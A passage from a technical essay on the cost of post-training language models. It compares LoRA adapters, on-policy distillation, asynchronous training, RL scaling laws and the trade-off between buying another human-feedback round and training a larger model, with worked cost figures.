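where $\gamma$ is a constant, $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, an adapter of rank 16 has 262,144 parameters instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. Gradients and optimizer data are needed only for the adapter, so training fits on little more hardware than generation does. The frozen model can also serve as the reference model for the KL penalty, which saves another copy.

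The saving in compute is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that a training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the usual FLOP, because it skips the gradients for the frozen parameters. The update falls from $6N$ to about $4N$ per token, and the version of GRPO that uses the least compute falls from $8N$ to $6N$. The saving in time is smaller still, because generation takes as long as before. In the eight-GPU example, the update would take 20 seconds instead of 30, and the whole step 110 instead of 120.

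How well an adapter works depends on how much the model has to learn. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters matched full training even at rank 1. The lab's explanation is that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer. About 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters to store them. By the same reasoning, 250,000 preference labels would also fit easily, though the lab didn't test preference training.

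In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from every token, adapters performed worse than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity. They also lost more performance with large batches, whatever their rank, and did worse when the researchers added them only to the attention layers. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full training, so a developer who keeps the full-training rate may wrongly conclude that adapters don't work.

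LoRA and full fine-tuning may also produce different models despite equal scores. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's parameters in structurally different ways. A developer training for conduct would want to check behaviour outside the training tasks before treating the two methods as interchangeable.

### On-policy distillation

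On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token that a student writes, reduces the number of answers that training needs. The reward for a token compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}-\log\pi_{\text{student}}$$

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is +0.2. Reinforcement learning might provide only one reward for an answer of several thousand tokens, whereas the teacher scores each token, which shows where the answer went wrong. Scoring text is also much faster than generating it, so the teacher can be large without taking up most of the training time.

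The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on answers written by a teacher model. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, is the average for a single attempt.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

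Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a similar experiment, which raised a student's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% with $1.7\times10^{20}$ FLOP, about half of it for the teacher. The laboratory extrapolated that further fine-tuning on teacher-written answers would have taken about 9 times as much compute if those answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write them.

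Its largest figure, a 50- to 100-fold saving in compute, comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the original model. The student matched the teacher in under 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and could use shorter answers and smaller batches. But distillation needed the teacher first, so the two stages together used 1 to 2% more compute than reinforcement learning alone.

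Distillation therefore saves money overall only if the teacher already exists or serves several students. Suppose training the teacher takes $T$ GPU-hours and $k$ students share it. At Qwen's figures, distillation is cheaper than separate reinforcement learning for each student if

$$\frac{T}{k}+1{,}800<17{,}920$$

A teacher that took 100,000 GPU-hours would have to be used to train at least seven students. A developer who releases a model in several sizes may have that many. A developer who uses somebody else's open model as the teacher doesn't spend $T$. The student also picks up the teacher's faults, and where conduct is concerned, these may matter more than the compute.

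Several developers merged specialist models in 2026, using one teacher for each domain. VESSL AI, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports a comparison from the paper that introduced the method. On one task, averaging the specialists' parameters scored 0.328, a more refined way of combining the parameters scored 0.857, and on-policy distillation scored 0.937. Distillation takes more compute than parameter averaging, which needs almost none, so its advantage here is quality.

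Distillation can also restore abilities that training has weakened between rounds. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of a company's internal documents and chat data, the model's score on following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as teacher brought the score back to 83%, and the model's knowledge of the documents rose slightly. The teacher already existed, and the process needed no new labels. A developer who adds new material every round could use the previous version as the teacher instead of repeating its preference training.

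*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about later research, reports that the method's token-by-token scoring is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

### Combining the savings

Savings multiply when one method reduces the number of answers and another reduces the compute needed for each. If distillation needs a tenth as many GPU-hours as reinforcement learning and asynchronous training makes each step 1.8 times as fast, combining them could cut GPU-hours by a factor of 18. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller because distillation can use shorter answers, which leave less idle time for asynchronous training to recover.

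The savings from methods that recover the same idle time can't simply be added together. The table applies different combinations of methods to the eight-GPU example, assuming that asynchronous training keeps every GPU busy.

| Methods | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Adapters | 110 |
| Speculative decoding for the long answer | 90 |
| Asynchronous training | 68 |
| Asynchronous training and speculative decoding | 64 |
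| Asynchronous training and adapters | 58 |

Speculative decoding saves 30 seconds per step when used alone, but only 4 seconds when training is asynchronous. Adapters save 10 seconds in both cases, which is a larger share of the asynchronous step because that step is shorter.

The memory savings from dropping the critic and from using adapters overlap, because a critic can be a second adapter on the same frozen model, which takes up little memory. A critic and a distillation teacher both help show which tokens were good, so a run with a teacher has little need for a critic. Critics can also conflict with asynchronous training, because they are most useful with small batches, which mean more frequent updates. If finished answers arrive at the same rate, going from 512 to 128 answers per update makes each answer four times as many policy versions old by the time the policy trains on it.

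None of these methods reduces the cost of human labels, so they would save little in the earlier five-round example with short answers. With 32,000-token rollouts, the estimated compute cost was $420,000, assuming the GPUs were never idle. If they were idle for 44% of the run, as in the synchronous eight-GPU example, compute would cost about $750,000. Asynchronous training could then save up to $330,000, more than the $250,000 spent on labels.

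## How to divide a fixed budget between model size, samples and training

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how large a model to train, how many answers to sample and how long to continue. With the same compute, a model a tenth of the size can generate and train on about ten times as many tokens. The form of GRPO that uses the least compute takes $8N$ FLOP per token for a model with $N$ parameters. At that rate, $10^{21}$ FLOP is enough for 1.8 million answers of 1,000 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model, or 18 million from a 7-billion-parameter one. Human labels cost the same for both models.

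Nearly all the scaling studies on this choice use verifiable rewards in mathematics or chess, so their numbers describe skill.

### Model size at equal compute

In the most direct test, the smaller model's extra tokens usually didn't make up for its size. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the results with

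$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

where $L$ is the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong, $C$ is the compute and $E(N)$ is a constant for each model size. The efficiency $k$ sets how fast errors fall. If it is 0.1, ten times the compute removes 21% of the errors. Larger models have a higher $k$, but it levels off towards $K_{\max}$.

Among models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models performed better at every compute budget. The 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because the same compute allowed more updates, but it fell behind later. The same formula fitted Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

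These comparisons leave out the compute used for pretraining, which had already given the larger models a better starting point. They apply to a developer who can choose among existing models, such as open ones, but not to one who would have to pretrain the larger model first.

They also rely on a reward that stays correct however good the policy becomes. With the reward models that Hou and colleagues used, larger policies gained less than smaller ones, possibly because a reward model of fixed size can't distinguish a very strong policy's good answers from its best ones. A developer training a larger model for conduct may therefore also need a better reward model.

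A model can sometimes be trained for longer on the same problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found no significant loss from using each problem up to 25 times, but the model overfitted when each was used 100 times. The gains from training barely carried over to code and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Ceilings and slopes

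The straight-line formula above has no ceiling: with enough compute, errors would fall to zero. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained for long enough to see performance level off. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, and described each run with an S-shaped curve:

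$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The pass rate $R$ starts at $R_0$ and approaches the ceiling $A$ as the compute $C$ grows. It is halfway between $R_0$ and $A$ when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper.

In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. Its ceiling was 64.5%, while a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. Tan and colleagues' formula is also a power law, so it probably holds only while a model is still improving quickly.

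The table shows fitted values for four versions of the researchers' recipe, ScaleRL. The standard version trains the 8-billion-parameter model on 768 answers per update, each up to about 14,000 tokens long.

| Version | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |
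| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Larger batches and longer answers slow the run down but raise its ceiling, so the best setting depends on the budget. The standard run reaches 90% of its total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000, according to the fitted curve. If the model starts at a pass rate of 30%, the run with larger batches overtakes the standard run only at about 38,000 GPU-hours. That crossing point is uncertain because the two runs' ceilings are only 3.5 points apart, and ceilings varied by up to about 2 points between repeated runs.

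Scout, the larger model, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. It had the highest performance ceiling by a clear margin, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used. That figure excludes pretraining.

Some changes to the software raised the ceiling with almost no extra compute. The program that generates answers and the one that updates the policy calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a bigger gain than from larger batches. Changing the loss function also raised it considerably.

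Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, mainly affected how fast the model improved. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best settings, undoing any one of them hardly moved the ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer with a weak recipe may therefore gain more from fixing it than from buying compute. Once the recipe is good, further gains have to come from batch size, answer length or model size.

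Early results can be misleading, because some methods that lead at small budgets level off at lower performance than others. The researchers ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting curves, and usually had to complete half the planned run before they could forecast the rest. Forecasts are therefore useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but using them to choose among many recipes takes a lot of compute.

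### More problems or more answers to each

Within a run, the developer can divide the sampling budget three ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of answers as

$$C=P\times n\times M$$

for $P$ problems per update, $n$ answers per problem and $M$ updates. With 32 problems per update, about a million answers allow 4,096 updates at 8 answers per problem, but only 64 updates at 512.

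The researchers used about 120,000 H200-hours to compare such divisions on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the main model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number reached 512, and raising it as high as 2,048 brought no further improvement. On problems the model initially solved at most 6% of the time, the best number levelled off sooner, because extra answers to a problem that the model never solves are wasted.

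On the easier problems, more answers mainly made the model reliable at what it could already do, while on the harder ones they helped it find solutions it rarely produced. More answers also reduced interference, where an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another.

The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of answers per problem. On the easier set, varying the number of problems changed the score by 1.9%, while varying the number of answers changed it by 9.2%. On the harder set, the two effects were 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend setting the answers per problem according to the budget, choosing the smallest number of problems per update that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

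In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the number of answers per problem made almost no difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and reduced the number of problems to keep the batch size fixed. Cheng and colleagues tried much higher numbers and found a benefit, though part of it may have come from larger batches, because they let the batch grow in their main comparison. When the batch size was fixed, long runs on the easier problems still did better with more answers per problem.

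A theoretical result seems to recommend the opposite. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in estimating a policy's average score from $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts. The part due to sampling is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

If every answer costs the same, the budget fixes $nK$. The second term then stays constant while the first shrinks as $n$ grows, so the bound is lowest with one answer to each of as many prompts as possible. More answers per prompt make sense only when reading the prompt is expensive. If reading a prompt costs $c_p$ and writing an answer costs $c_a$, the best number is

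$$K^*=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{c_p}{c_a}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

If a long document takes eight times as much compute to read as an answer takes to write, the rule gives four answers per document. Mathematics problems are usually much shorter than their solutions, so the rule gives one answer per problem.

The two recommendations differ because one is for estimating a score and the other is for improving it. For an estimate, a second answer to the same prompt partly repeats the information in the first. GRPO training needs answers to the same prompt that earn different rewards, so a single answer is useless. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 8 answers has a 34% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 96% chance. Cheng and colleagues also trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, so putting more problems in each batch added no new ones.

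A developer can apply both results by training on many answers to each problem but testing the policy on one answer to each of many prompts. Neither result covers which answers people should label.

### Generation, updates and feedback

Wilhelm and Kao divide a run's compute into generating answers, updating the policy and scoring answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO and low-rank adapters, making the number of updates inversely proportional to model size. In one setting, the smallest model received 62 updates and the largest received 13.

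For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the best runs with rule-based rewards spent about 72% of their compute on updates. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored the steps of each solution, the figure was about 44%. These look like recommendations, but they follow almost entirely from the way the paper counts compute. It treats an update with adapters as taking at least 85% of the compute of a full update. At the usual $2N$ for generation and $6N$ for a full update, the update share with rule-based rewards is

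$$\frac{0.85\times6N}{2N+0.85\times6N}=0.72$$

With a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it is

$$\frac{0.85\times6\times3}{2\times(3+7)+0.85\times6\times3}=0.43$$

Changing the adapter's size or training for longer hardly changes the shares of compute spent on generating answers and updating the model. Longer training adds to both in the same proportion. To change the shares much, a developer would have to discard some answers before the update or train on each answer several times.

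The results don't identify a best division either. Across the five reward systems, the best accuracy on two mathematics tests ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%. With 500 questions in total, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences could be due to chance. When Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict reward from the update share, predicting the same reward for every share gave the lowest average error.

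A strong reward model takes a smaller share of the compute budget when the policy is larger. In the second calculation, the reward model uses 40% of all the compute. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, the same reward model would use less than 3%.

### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

A developer that pretrains its own models can also move compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Testing different splits on ordinary language models would be very expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess. It pretrains models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tunes them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. It also trains models of four sizes on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning, with a reward only if every move is right.

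Their joint law predicts the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt:

$$R=f(L_{\text{pre}})+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretraining loss, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss raises the score at any given amount of reinforcement learning compute, and more pretraining tokens increase $g$, the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute.

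For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds $a$ points and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds $g$. The best share for reinforcement learning is then

$$\frac{g}{a+g}$$

A 5% share for reinforcement learning means that a tenfold increase in pretraining brings 19 times as much improvement as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. At 32%, it brings only about twice as much. The share rises as further pretraining brings less improvement.

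In this simplified case, the formula gives the share of money as well as of compute. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining, because generation is slow, the developer should still spend 32% of the money on reinforcement learning, but that will buy only 19% of the total FLOP.

When the researchers extended the law to models and budgets they hadn't tested, the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. There are several reasons not to carry those percentages over to a large language model:

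- The law covers the part of the curve where scores are still rising steadily. It has no ceiling, and on easy puzzles it already failed for the stronger models.
- The extrapolation stops at $10^{21}$ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the $10^{26}$ that a leading laboratory may spend on one model.
- The chess models pretrained only on chess, the skill the puzzles tested. A language model's pretraining serves many uses besides the one that reinforcement learning improves.
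- The best division depends on the measure. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning added little for the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement, but they didn't work out how best to divide compute for this model.

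The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning may not keep rising as the budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much simpler learner made of single-layer networks. In that model, the best share first rises and then falls, because more supervised fine-tuning beforehand improves the final result. Errors in the fine-tuning labels raise the best share for reinforcement learning, which doesn't use those labels. The model is too simple to predict the turning point for a real system, but it is a reason not to extend the chess trend indefinitely. It also leaves out the cost of labels.

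### One more round or a larger model

None of these studies varies the number of human-feedback rounds against model size. The closest comparisons each change only one of the two, or change too much at once:

- Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a single size of policy.
- Bai and colleagues updated Anthropic's assistant weekly, but compared policy sizes in a separate experiment.
- Dong and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, that scored 21.2 after a single pass of DPO. Their own 8-billion-parameter model beat it after either one pass or three rounds. The small model started from a newer base, so the comparison doesn't show that extra rounds can replace size.

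A developer can still work out the costs. Suppose it has finished the five rounds in the earlier example with a 70-billion-parameter policy. It can now buy a sixth round, or train a larger model on the labels it already has. This calculation assumes that:

- a suitable larger model already exists, so there is no pretraining to pay for
- the old labels work for the larger model, although a smaller one wrote the answers
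- the policy restarts from its fine-tuned version each round, so the larger model needs only one training run
- the reward model grows with the policy, and compute costs rise in proportion to size.

Let $L$ be the price of a round's labels and $c$ the compute for one training run at the current size. A sixth round costs $L+c$, and training a model $s$ times as large costs $sc$. The larger model is the cheaper option if

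$$s<1+\frac{L}{c}$$

| Answers and labels | Labels per round | Compute per run | Larger model is cheaper up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, human labels | $50,000 | $1,700 | 30 times the size |
| 1,000 tokens, AI labels | $1,700 | $1,700 | 2 times |
| 32,000 tokens, human labels | $50,000 | $84,000 | 1.6 times |

With short answers and human labels, moving to a 140-billion-parameter model costs about $3,400, while a sixth round costs almost $52,000. Cheap AI labels or long answers remove most of the larger model's cost advantage. With 32,000-token answers, doubling the model's size costs $168,000 and another round costs $134,000.

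The first assumption matters most, because pretraining a 140-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, the number used for Llama 2, would cost about $3.2 million by the $6N$ rule. The same money would pay for more than 60 further rounds with short answers, so pretraining the larger model makes sense only if the developer also wants it for other reasons.

A larger model also costs more to run each time it answers a question. If generation runs at a quarter of pretraining speed, the extra 70 billion parameters add about $1,070 per billion tokens generated. That cancels the $48,000 saved on labels after about 45 billion tokens, or 90 million answers of 500 tokens. For a popular assistant, improving the smaller model may therefore be cheaper in the long run, even though its labels cost more.

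It is harder to estimate how much each option would add to quality. The first round can improve a model a great deal. InstructGPT's small model, for example, beat a pretrained model more than 100 times its size. Later rounds usually add less. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model's average reward rose by 1.29 after the first round and 0.97 after the second, about 75% as much. If gains kept shrinking at that rate, a sixth round would add about a quarter as much as the first. In the negotiation games, the fourth round added only a twentieth as much as the first.

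Training for longer on the old labels isn't a good substitute for either option. In the same 7-billion-parameter experiment, extra passes over the first round's data brought no significant gain. Tang and colleagues' bound is consistent with the earlier results on coverage, in that labelling the current policy's answers can reduce the error from the reward model's mistakes, but adding prompts or rollouts doesn't.

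A larger reward model is cheaper to try first. Doubling the size of the reward model alone would add about $600 to a run with short answers. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust during RLHF, but Hou and colleagues' larger reward model gave worse chat results in one test.

With short answers, the developer can also test both options before choosing one. Training the 140-billion-parameter model on the existing labels costs $3,400. Buying 5,000 fresh labels and retraining the current model costs about $6,700. Comparing each new model with the current one 1,000 times, at $1 per human comparison, adds $2,000 and measures each win rate to within about 3 points. The whole test costs about $12,000, less than a quarter of the price of a sixth round. The test will probably understate the gain from a full round, because it uses only a tenth of the labels.
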